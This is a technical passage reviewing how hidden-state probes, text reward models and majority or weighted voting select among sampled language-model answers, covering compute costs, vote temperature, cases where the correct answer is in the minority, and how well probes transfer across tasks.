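| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.6% | 15.0% | 29.0% | 30.3% |

On these two benchmarks, the average gain was 4.2 points, and 4.6 points for models that Yu, Sun and colleagues had first finetuned on answers filtered by the probe. Across all seven benchmarks, the average gain for the finetuned Qwen3-8B was about 1.1 points. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the reasoning in the prompt may not be the main cause of the larger gains on ParamBench.

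Much of the gain may come from removing unnecessary settings rather than from choosing between values. Yu, Sun and colleagues tried several selection rules and used the one that worked best on training data. One type of rule keeps the greedy values and only removes settings that the probe marks as doubtful. For the finetuned models, a rule of this type was selected in six of the eight runs for which the paper reports the selected rule. Removing an unnecessary setting doesn't require the probe to distinguish a right value from a wrong one. The comparison also lacks a majority vote, which could remove settings that few candidates include.

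### What does selection cost?

Generating the candidates takes most of the computing. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For an 8-billion-parameter generator and a solution of 1,000 tokens in 20 steps, this gives the following rough costs per candidate:

| Task | Operations | Share of generation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the solution | 16 trillion | 100% |
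| Linear probe on one token | 8,000 | Practically 0% |
| HSRM | 0.1 billion | 0.0007% |
| SWIFT | 0.5 billion | 0.003% |
| ReProbe | Up to 20 billion | 0.1% |
| TrajSelector | 24 billion | 0.15% |
| 55M text verifier | 110 billion | 0.7% |
| 7B text reward model | 15 trillion | 95% |

TrajSelector needs little computation despite its size because it processes 20 vectors instead of 1,000 tokens. The 7B reward model must process every candidate in full, which nearly doubles the total computation. The total time increases by less than that because a model can process many existing tokens at once but must generate new ones one by one. The reward model needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, compared with 4 to 7 megabytes for HSRM.

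For the cost of generating eight candidates and scoring them with the 7B model, a user could generate about 16 and score them with HSRM, but the extra candidates may not help. Li and Zhu found that going from 8 to 64 candidates on GSM8K improved HSRM's accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. They suggest that its accuracy was already close to coverage, which is plausible for the larger generators, where accuracy was about 95%. On hard problems, the money may be better spent on the stronger 7B verifier.

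The table leaves out the computing needed for training. For GSM8K, Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions to each of 500 training problems, 32,000 in total. That takes about as much computing as scoring 34,000 candidates with the 7B model, so HSRM would save computing only after about 4,200 questions with eight candidates each. The user has to repeat this training for every new generator.

The storage needed depends on the method. SWIFT reads every layer at every token, and saving all of those vectors for one 10,000-token solution would take about 2.7 gigabytes for an 8B model. Scoring doesn't require saving them, because SWIFT's formula needs only two running totals. But the software must compute these totals during generation, and standard software may not be set up to do so.

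### Who can use it, and on which models?

These methods don't work through an interface that returns only text, but a company can use them on its own model, and anyone can use them on an open model. Guo and colleagues also trained a version of SWIFT that reads only the logits, for closed models that provide them. It averaged 52.8% on MATH, compared with 57.5% for the full version and 52.9% for the best published reward model. Another workaround is to feed a closed model's answers to an open model and probe the open model's hidden states, but the open model must reread every candidate, which removes most of the saving in computation.

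The largest generator in these selection results is Qwen3-32B, used in the tool-call experiment. The mathematics results for HSRM and TrajSelector go no higher than 14 billion parameters. These models are much weaker than the best available in 2026. The results don't show a consistent trend with size. HSRM's lead over simple rules mostly disappears above 1.7 billion parameters, and TrajSelector's lead over the vote is smallest for the 14B model. But in the tool-call experiment, reranking helped Qwen3-32B on ParamBench about as much as it helped the 14B model.

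## Should the probe replace the majority vote or be combined with it?

The vote and the probe use different information, so combining them can work better than either alone. A majority vote uses only the agreement among candidates, best-of-*n* uses only their scores, and a weighted vote uses both. Weighted voting has beaten plain voting in most tests, but on hard mathematics a good probe has sometimes done better on its own.

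### Ten candidates, three rules

Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of two questions, and a probe assigns these made-up scores:

| | Correct answer | Main wrong answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Second question | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3 |

On the first question, the vote returns the correct answer, which has five of the ten candidates. Best-of-*n* returns a wrong answer with three candidates, because one of them happened to score 0.9. On the second question, the vote returns a wrong answer with six candidates, while best-of-*n* returns the correct answer because its three candidates have the highest scores.

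A weighted vote adds up the scores $s_i$ of all the candidates that give the same answer $a$, and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$W(a)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} s_i$$

The weighted vote gets both questions right. The correct answer wins by 2.9 to 1.6 on the first and by 2.1 to 1.6 on the second.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, add a way to adjust the balance between counts and scores. They replace each score with $e^{s_i/T}$ before adding. This $T$ is a temperature for the votes and has nothing to do with the sampling temperature. A large $T$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small one gives almost all the weight to the highest score. Here is how the total weight divides between the correct answer and the main wrong one:

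| $T$ | First question: correct | First question: wrong | Second question: correct | Second question: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (plain vote) | 50% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 40% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 34% | 50% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 51% | 43% | 71% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 79% | 97% | 3% |
| Near zero (top score) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Only the middle settings of $T$ give the correct answer to both questions. The best $T$ depends on the scale of the scores, so it must be tuned on labelled questions.

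The scale of the scores affects a weighted vote even without a temperature. In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) ask a model to judge its own answer, and they define the resulting score as the probability of a "correct" verdict in one place and as the odds in another. Best-of-*n* chooses the same answer under either definition. In a weighted vote, an answer with a probability of 0.99 has 1.1 times the weight of one with 0.9 if the weights are probabilities, but 11 times if they are odds.

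### What happens with many samples?

As *n* grows, each answer's total approaches *n* times its share of the samples times its average score. The correct answer therefore beats a particular wrong answer in the long run if

$$\frac{\text{average score of the correct answer}}{\text{average score of the wrong answer}} > \frac{\text{share of the wrong answer}}{\text{share of the correct answer}}$$

This protects the weighted vote from the worst failure of best-of-*n*, where a few overrated wrong candidates eventually win. A single high score hardly changes the total when there are a thousand candidates. But it also means extra samples won't correct the answer to a question where the inequality fails. In the Welsh town example, 29 samples answered Caerleon and one answered Blaenavon, so Blaenavon's score would have to be more than 29 times Caerleon's average to win. A probe that gave Blaenavon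 0.9 would need to give Caerleon an average of less than about 0.03.

The Volvo B58 question shows the same problem with real scores. The probe scored "Volvo" higher than "BMW", but Gemma answered "BMW" far more often. Multiplying each answer's score by its probability gives about 0.018 for "BMW" and 0.001 for "Volvo", so a weighted vote would return "BMW".

### Does weighting improve on plain voting?

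Taubenfeld's team tested the idea on nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters and four sets of reasoning questions. They scored each response by the model's average token probability or by asking the model to judge its own response, either by stating its confidence or through P(True). None of these scores came from a probe. The table gives the results with ten candidates, averaged over models and datasets.

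| Score | Calibration error | Same-question pairs in the right order | Relative gain in accuracy over plain voting | Samples plain voting needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 0.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 0.4% | 14.4 |
| Token probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 0.8% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 1.1% | 18.6 |

The gains in accuracy are small. A relative gain of 1.1% would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 60.7%. The saving in samples is larger because plain voting improves slowly and needs many more samples to gain even that much. When plain voting needed more than 30 samples, Taubenfeld and colleagues counted 31, so the last column may understate the saving. The gains follow exactly the same order as the within-question results, but the best-calibrated score helped least.

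One argument for weighting the vote uses a model that is right 60% of the time and has only one wrong alternative. Plain voting needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, but fewer than ten are enough if every correct candidate has twice the weight of a wrong one. However, voting would be unnecessary with scores that reliable, because picking the highest-scoring candidate (best-of-*n*) would be right whenever the sample contained a correct answer, which happens 94% of the time with three samples. Weighting is useful when the scores carry some information but individual scores are unreliable.

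Prompted scores can also require a lot of computation, whereas a probe supplies a weight for every candidate with almost none. The prompts in Taubenfeld's experiments added only about 20 tokens per candidate, because the model could reuse its earlier computation. But in Petullo, George and colleagues' *VecCISC* (2026), a separate language model call rated each solution, and these calls used 77% of all tokens. To save tokens, they grouped similar solutions with the same answer and rated one from each group. They report a 47% cut in total tokens, although their 36% cut in rating tokens would account for a cut of only about 28%.

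### Weighted voting with a trained probe

The most direct comparison of a probe, a vote and a combination of the two is in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026), by Kim, Jang and colleagues. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Their probe was a neural network with one hidden layer that read the last token of each final answer. They trained it on 64 solutions to each of 224 problems. The last column shows results for a larger network that reads all the candidates together.

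| Problems | Majority vote | Probe | Probe-weighted vote | Joint verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73.2% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 76.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 48.4% | 51.1% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| AMC12 | 44.0% | 52.7% | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| AIME | 35.9% | 49.0% | 47.9% | 51.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 27.9% | 33.4% | 32.1% | 35.4% |

The probe beats the vote on all five datasets, by 13 points on AIME, whereas probes and voting roughly tied on trivia with Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Part of the lead may come from unfinished solutions. Kim and colleagues stopped each solution at 4,096 tokens and then prompted the model for a final answer, so some candidates were forced guesses. A plain vote gives these guesses full weight, while a probe can learn to score them low. A vote among only the finished solutions would have been a useful comparison.

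Adding the vote to the probe made little difference. It gained about a point on three datasets and lost about a point on AIME and Omni-MATH, the two hardest. In one Omni-MATH example with 16 candidates, the probe gave its highest score to the only correct solution, but the weighted vote chose a wrong answer that more candidates shared.

The results for other models vary more. Weighting raised the probe's accuracy on AIME from 61.2% to 63.6% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but lowered it from 52.2% to 50.9% for Qwen3-1.7B. On MATH, it raised accuracy from 23.9% to 33.8% for Llama-3.2-1B, which doesn't have a separate reasoning stage. The comparison for these three models doesn't include plain voting, so most of Llama's gain might have come from voting alone.

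Kim's team also tried weighting the votes with scores from the text verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Weighted voting did worse than selecting the verifier's top-scoring candidate on all five datasets, by 8 points on AIME. The team added the raw scores without tuning a temperature, so weights that favored high-scoring candidates more strongly might have preserved more of the verifier's advantage.

Voting also depends on recognising when two answers are the same. Kim and colleagues used algebra software to match answers such as 1/2 and 0.5. When they replaced it with a text-similarity measure that judged about 89% of pairs correctly, the weighted vote's accuracy on Omni-MATH fell from 32.1% to 30.1%. With random matching, it fell to 24.6%, about the same as a single sample. Best-of-*n* doesn't need to match answers, so it is easier to use for open-ended responses.

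### Do single-candidate scores fall behind as *n* grows?

*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) found that a score called stable rank sometimes became less accurate with more samples, in an experiment that used up to 99 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Stable rank measures how widely a response's hidden states spread over different directions. It isn't a probe, because it isn't trained on right and wrong answers.

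Their explanation is that correct answers tend to agree while errors scatter, so a larger sample gives the vote stronger evidence. A rule that picks the top-scoring answer can't use this agreement and becomes more exposed to outliers as the sample grows. They argue that stable rank is especially vulnerable because a long-winded wrong answer can score higher than a short correct one. They didn't test this explanation separately.

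By this argument, a score can fall behind the vote as the number of candidates grows, but it doesn't have to. On AIME, Kim's probe improved from 37.7% to 49.0% as the number of candidates rose from 4 to 64, while the vote improved from 32.5% to 35.9%. The argument also assumes that errors scatter, which isn't true on questions where the model keeps repeating one wrong answer.

### Scoring all the candidates together

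A weighted vote adds up the fixed scores of matching answers, while the joint verifier in Kim's experiment can use the other candidates when it scores each one. The verifier is a single transformer layer that takes in the hidden states of every candidate's answer tokens. Some of its connections run only between matching answers, and others run between all candidates. It also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer, and it averages the raw scores of matching answers before turning them into probabilities.

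With 64 candidates, the joint verifier beat both the probe and the probe-weighted vote on every dataset, by 1 to 5 points. The largest gain, on AMC12, amounts to only about six of the 134 problems. With four candidates, the joint verifier was no better than the probe-weighted vote.

The network's extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement. When Kim and colleagues trained the same design on one candidate at a time, it did worse than the simpler probe on all five datasets. But they didn't compare the joint verifier with the simplest learned combination, a classifier that receives only the probe's score and the answer's share of the vote. That comparison would show whether the other candidates' hidden states add anything beyond how much the candidates agree.

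Prompting a language model to compare the candidates was less effective than the joint verifier. On AIME with 16 candidates, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model chose correctly 35.6% of the time when it read all the solutions, nearly the same as the vote, while the joint verifier chose correctly 46.2% of the time. The verifier took 0.006 seconds per group, and the prompted model took about 130 seconds.

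A learned combination can also work without the generator's hidden states. Marina and colleagues trained a set of decision trees on five features, including the answer's length, how its vote count compares with that of the most common answer, and how similar the reasoning is among candidates that agree. With 99 samples, the relative gain in accuracy over plain voting was 6.8% on PopQA and 8.0% on HotpotQA, both sets of factual questions, and 3.6% on MATH-500. A probe's score could be added as a sixth feature.

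### When the correct answer is in the minority

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, reports a verifier's results separately for questions where most candidates are right and questions where most are wrong. The verifier is a second language model, not a probe, and is trained to reconstruct the first model's reasoning from the question and the answer. It scores each candidate by the average token log-probability it assigns to the reasoning the first model wrote.

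The first model was Qwen3-0.6B, with 32 candidates per question. The tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. Korman included only mixed questions.

| Questions | Number | Random choice | Majority vote | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, most candidates wrong | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, most candidates right | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |
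| GSM8K, all mixed | 472 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| Countdown, most candidates wrong | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, most candidates right | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Countdown, all mixed | 3,483 | 56.1% | 75.3% | 96.9% |

On GSM8K, compared with the majority vote, the verifier gains about 27 questions where the correct answer is in the minority and loses about 23 where it is in the majority. The overall difference is small enough to be noise. On Countdown, the verifier easily beats the majority vote, but a few lines of code could check whether an expression uses the right numbers and reaches the target, so a learned verifier isn't needed. The GSM8K result is a better guide to tasks where checking an answer is hard.

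### Can the split of answers show when to trust the probe?

A system that could always tell which group a GSM8K question belonged to could use Korman's verifier when most candidates were wrong and the majority vote when most were right. It would get about 81% of the mixed questions right, five percentage points more than the verifier alone. But Korman formed the groups using the correct answers, which a real system wouldn't have.

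The split of sampled answers is only a partial guide to correctness, because even a large majority can be wrong. But it does show when no answer has a clear lead.

This suggests using the vote when one answer has a large majority, and the probe when the leading answers are close or no answer is common. In Orgad and colleagues' trivia results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe clearly beat the vote when the answers were closely divided or widely scattered. Switching this way would keep some of those gains and avoid most of the probe's losses on questions the model usually gets right, but it would miss cases like Blaenavon, where the probe's advantage is largest. Neither Kim's nor Korman's comparison includes such a switch.

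A weighted vote already makes this switch gradually. The minority's average score must be more than 1.5 times the majority's to overturn a six-to-four split, and more than nine times to overturn a nine-to-one split. Tuning $T$ changes how much higher the minority's scores must be.

Korman compared votes with verifier scores for a related decision, when to stop sampling. One rule stopped once the leading answer was a set number of votes ahead, and the other stopped at the first candidate whose verifier score passed a threshold. With an average of about two candidates per question, the vote rule got 69.4% of the mixed GSM8K questions right and the verifier rule got 74.7%. With about eight, the two rules were nearly equal, at 75.6% and 76.2%. A lead in votes takes several samples to build, so a score is most useful when the system can draw only a few.

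## Does a probe trained on one task work on another?

Training a probe takes labelled answers, but a selector would be most useful where those are scarce. Yu and colleagues, who trained probes to check the values in tool calls, point out that a company collects users' requests in its logs for free, but an expert who knows the software has to write and check every correct call field by field. A probe that worked on tasks it wasn't trained on would avoid that work.

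A probe trained on one task seems to work on similar tasks, such as another set of mathematics problems. On tasks that need different skills, it rarely beats a score that is computed from the model's own output and needs no labels.

### Ten tasks, one probe at a time

Orgad and colleagues trained linear probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Besides TriviaQA, Winobias and Math, the datasets include:

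- HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with and without the relevant documents
- Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with the relevant documents
- Movies, which asks who played a given character
- Winogrande, a set of everyday reasoning puzzles about pronouns
- NLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another
- IMDB, which asks whether a film review is positive

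Each probe was tested using the token and layer that worked best on the test dataset. This slightly favours the probes, because finding that token and layer takes labelled answers from the new task.

Most pairs of datasets gave an AUROC above 0.5, but most transferred probes did little better than a simple baseline, the lowest logit that the model gave to any exact answer token. Orgad and colleagues compared the two by subtracting the baseline's AUROC from the probe's. If a transferred probe reaches 0.74 on a task where the baseline reaches 0.75, the difference is −0.01, and the probe is no better than a score that needs no training. An AUROC above 0.5 is therefore not enough to show that a probe has learned a general signal of correctness.

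When probes did transfer, it was mostly between tasks that need similar skills. They transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which test factual recall, and among Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, which test common sense. Transfer between TriviaQA and Math was asymmetric, which Orgad and colleagues couldn't explain.

The size of the hurdle varies a lot between tasks. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

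| Test task | Baseline | Probe trained on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Movies | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA with documents | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Natural Questions with documents | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Winobias | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Winogrande | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| NLI | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Math | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The transfer among factual tasks is the more impressive of the two exceptions. To beat the baseline on TriviaQA, a transferred probe must score above 0.75, which is most of the way from chance to the 0.85 of a probe trained on TriviaQA itself. On the three common-sense tasks, the baseline is close to guessing, so even a weak probe beats it.

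Orgad and colleagues infer that the apparent transfer between other tasks probably comes from information already in the logits. This is plausible, but two scores can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. Testing whether the probe and the logit baseline together beat the baseline alone would show whether the probe adds any information.

### A reversed signal can count as transfer

The measure in this test was not the ordinary AUROC but

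$$\max(\text{AUROC},\; 1-\text{AUROC})$$

Orgad and colleagues count an AUROC of 0.3 on the new task as 0.7, to include cases where the same direction carries information about correctness but points the other way. This makes sense for studying what hidden states contain, but it is misleading for selecting answers. A probe with a within-question AUROC of 0.3 gives the wrong answer the higher score in 70% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so best-of-*n* would usually do worse than choosing at random.

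This measure also can't fall below 0.5, so results above 0.5 are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. On Winogrande, any probe would beat the baseline's 0.48, unless the baseline were scored the same way, which would raise it to 0.52.

Reversed signals do occur. In the same paper's tests of the base Mistral-7B on NLI, wrong answers nearly always had a higher average probability over the exact answer tokens than right ones. The AUROC was 0.02, which the formula would turn into 0.98.

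A few labels from the new task are enough to detect a strong reversal. Suppose a probe scores the right answer above the wrong one in only 30% of pairs. In a sample of 11 independent pairs, it will misorder most of them about 92% of the time, and the user can then flip the sign of its scores. Detecting a weak reversal takes far more pairs.

### Does selection itself carry over?

The ten-dataset test used one greedy answer per question, so it can't show whether a transferred probe would choose well among several answers to the same question. The gains Orgad and colleagues got from selecting answers all came from probes trained on the same task they were tested on.

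Li and Zhu trained their scorer, HSRM, on either GSM8K or MATH-500, then tested it on a harder dataset, OlympiadBench, where it chose among eight solutions to each of 523 problems. With all four sizes of Qwen3, HSRM beat the 55-million-parameter text verifier trained on the same data. It came close to the 7-billion-parameter reward model.

This is good evidence that a scorer can transfer from easier to harder mathematics. Whether the transferred scorer is worth using is less clear, because the test didn't include majority vote or the simple rules that rival HSRM elsewhere. Even when Li and Zhu trained HSRM on OlympiadBench, it beat the best simple rule by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, so a small loss in transfer could erase that advantage. Coverage was also much higher than any selector's accuracy.

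*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* provides a second test of selection. It trains a probe only on TriviaQA, then uses it to choose answers on TriviaQA and three other factual datasets. Averaged over the two models, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.73 on TriviaQA and 0.61 on the other three. The new questions may simply be harder to rank, since the AUROC of answer frequency, which requires no training, also fell, from 0.74 to 0.61. A probe trained on each of the new datasets would show how much of the drop comes from transfer.

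The accuracy of the selected answers followed a similar pattern. The probe was on average 0.2 points behind majority vote on TriviaQA and about 0.7 points behind on the other datasets, mostly because of one bad result for Qwen on NQ-open. Transfer between factual datasets therefore did little visible harm, but the probe had little advantage over the vote to lose.

Transfer results also depend on what counts as a new task. Yu and colleagues split their ParamBench dataset by API, the software service that the model calls, training on 57 APIs and testing on 24 others. The gains from reranking on ParamBench, such as 4.4 points for the finetuned Qwen3-8B and 8.6 for the finetuned Qwen3-14B, therefore came on services absent from the probe's training data.

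The same probe had an AUROC of 0.986 on its own dataset, which fell only to 0.982 when Yu and colleagues applied it to the model's next training checkpoint. But they report that a probe gets worse when the dataset, the model or the sampling temperature changes, and they train a new one for each dataset. Temperature is the easiest of these changes to overlook, and a user who raises it to increase coverage could also make the probe less reliable.

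### The ranking can survive when the probabilities don't

Moving to a new task can shift every score by a similar amount. Suppose that all the hidden states on the new task differ from those in training by the same vector $m$. The raw score of each candidate becomes

$$r' = w\cdot(h+m)+b = r + w\cdot m$$

The added term is the same for every candidate, so best-of-*n* still returns the same answer, but the probabilities can change a lot. If the shift lowers every raw score by 2, a probability of 0.9 drops to 0.55, and a probability of 0.6 drops to 0.17. A system that refuses to answer when the top probability is below 0.7 would have answered before the shift but refuses after it.

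A weighted vote can change too. Suppose one candidate gives answer A with a score of 0.9, and two candidates give answer B with scores of 0.6 each. B wins by 1.2 to 0.9 before the shift, but A wins by 0.55 to 0.34 after it. Best-of-*n* chooses A both times. Weighted voting protects against a few overrated candidates, but it is more sensitive than best-of-*n* to a change in the scale of the scores.

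*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* shows that a probe's probabilities can fail to carry over to another task. The researchers applied the TriviaQA probe to Qwen3-14B's answers to MATH-500 without further training, scoring only the 70% of responses in which the model had stated its confidence in a readable form. The probe's AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.638 for the stated confidence, but its calibration error rose from 0.015 on TriviaQA to 0.398. The model got 94% of these answers right, so the probe's scores must have averaged only about 0.55 to 0.65.

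The paper's explanation is that the researchers fitted the probe's scale on TriviaQA, where the model was right 73% of the time. This can account for only part of the error. On TriviaQA, the probe's mean squared error was 0.081, which for a well-calibrated probe implies an average score of about 0.89 for right answers and 0.30 for wrong ones. With the same averages on MATH-500, the overall average would be

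$$0.944 \times 0.89 + 0.056 \times 0.30 \approx 0.86$$

This is only about 0.09 below the true accuracy, so most of the error must come from correct answers scoring lower in mathematics than in trivia. A shift in the hidden states would have this effect.

A uniform shift is easy to correct by adding one constant to every raw score. A hundred or so labelled answers from the new task could give a reasonable estimate of that constant. Correcting a bad ranking requires changing the probe's direction, which involves thousands of weights.

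The AUROC of 0.864 doesn't show whether the TriviaQA probe can choose between solutions to the same mathematics problem. It is pooled across problems, so the probe may mostly be recognising the few problems that Qwen often gets wrong. The paper gives no within-question AUROC for MATH-500.

Even when both tasks consist of factual questions, a probe's calibration on the training task is a poor guide to its calibration on the other. For each model, the researchers found 40 versions of the probe, differing in layer and other settings, that did almost equally well on TriviaQA validation questions. On EntityQuestions, the version they chose for Qwen had a calibration error of 0.014, while the worst of the 40 had an error of 0.079. A user who needs a threshold therefore needs some labelled answers from the new task.

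### Is there one direction for truth?

Orgad and colleagues conclude from their own test that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill, and that earlier work may have overstated how well probes generalize. They cite Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) as an argument for a universal signal, in which right and wrong answers differ along the same direction in every task. If such a signal existed, one probe could select answers for every task.

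The choice isn't all or nothing, because two directions can be partly aligned. As an illustration, suppose that right and wrong answers are equally far apart in both tasks, and that the scores have the same normally distributed noise in every direction. A probe with an AUROC of 0.92 on its own task would then do as follows on the other:

| Angle between the two tasks' directions | AUROC on the new task |
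|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.89 |
| 60° | 0.76 |
| 90° | 0.50 |
| 120° | 0.24 |

An AUROC of 0.76 on a new task could thus come from a signal that the two tasks only partly share. Angles above 90° reverse the signal, and Orgad and colleagues' measure counts a reversed signal as transfer.

Orgad and colleagues suggest training a probe on several tasks at once to improve transfer. They point to Bürger and colleagues' *Truth is Universal*, which combined affirmative and negated statements in its training data. But those were prepared statements, and a mixture of trivia, mathematics and common sense is much more varied.

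A probe trained on a mix of tasks can do well on all of them even if there is no universal direction. Under the same assumptions, a probe halfway between two tasks' perpendicular directions would have an AUROC of 0.84 on both tasks. A probe that weighted ten perpendicular directions equally would reach 0.67 on each of those ten tasks, but only 0.50 on an eleventh whose direction was perpendicular to the rest. A better test is to leave one task out of training and use the probe to select answers on it.

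To be useful for selection, the probe's direction must separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question. A pooled AUROC on the left-out task wouldn't be enough to show this, because it also compares answers to different questions.

### Labelling a little of the new task

Training a new probe may be easier than transferring an old one, because one reference answer can label every candidate for a question. Li and Zhu varied the number of training problems for HSRM with Qwen3-1.7B. On GSM8K, accuracy was 83.4% with 25 problems and 86.2% with 500. On MATH-500, it was 75.5% with 10 problems and 77.8% with 125.

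With the smallest training sets, HSRM did about as well as the best simple rule on GSM8K (25 problems) and slightly worse on MATH-500 (10 problems), so training it wasn't worthwhile. A linear probe has far fewer weights to fit and might need fewer examples, but these results suggest planning for at least a hundred or so labelled questions. With fewer, the labels may be more useful for checking whether a transferred probe beats the vote.
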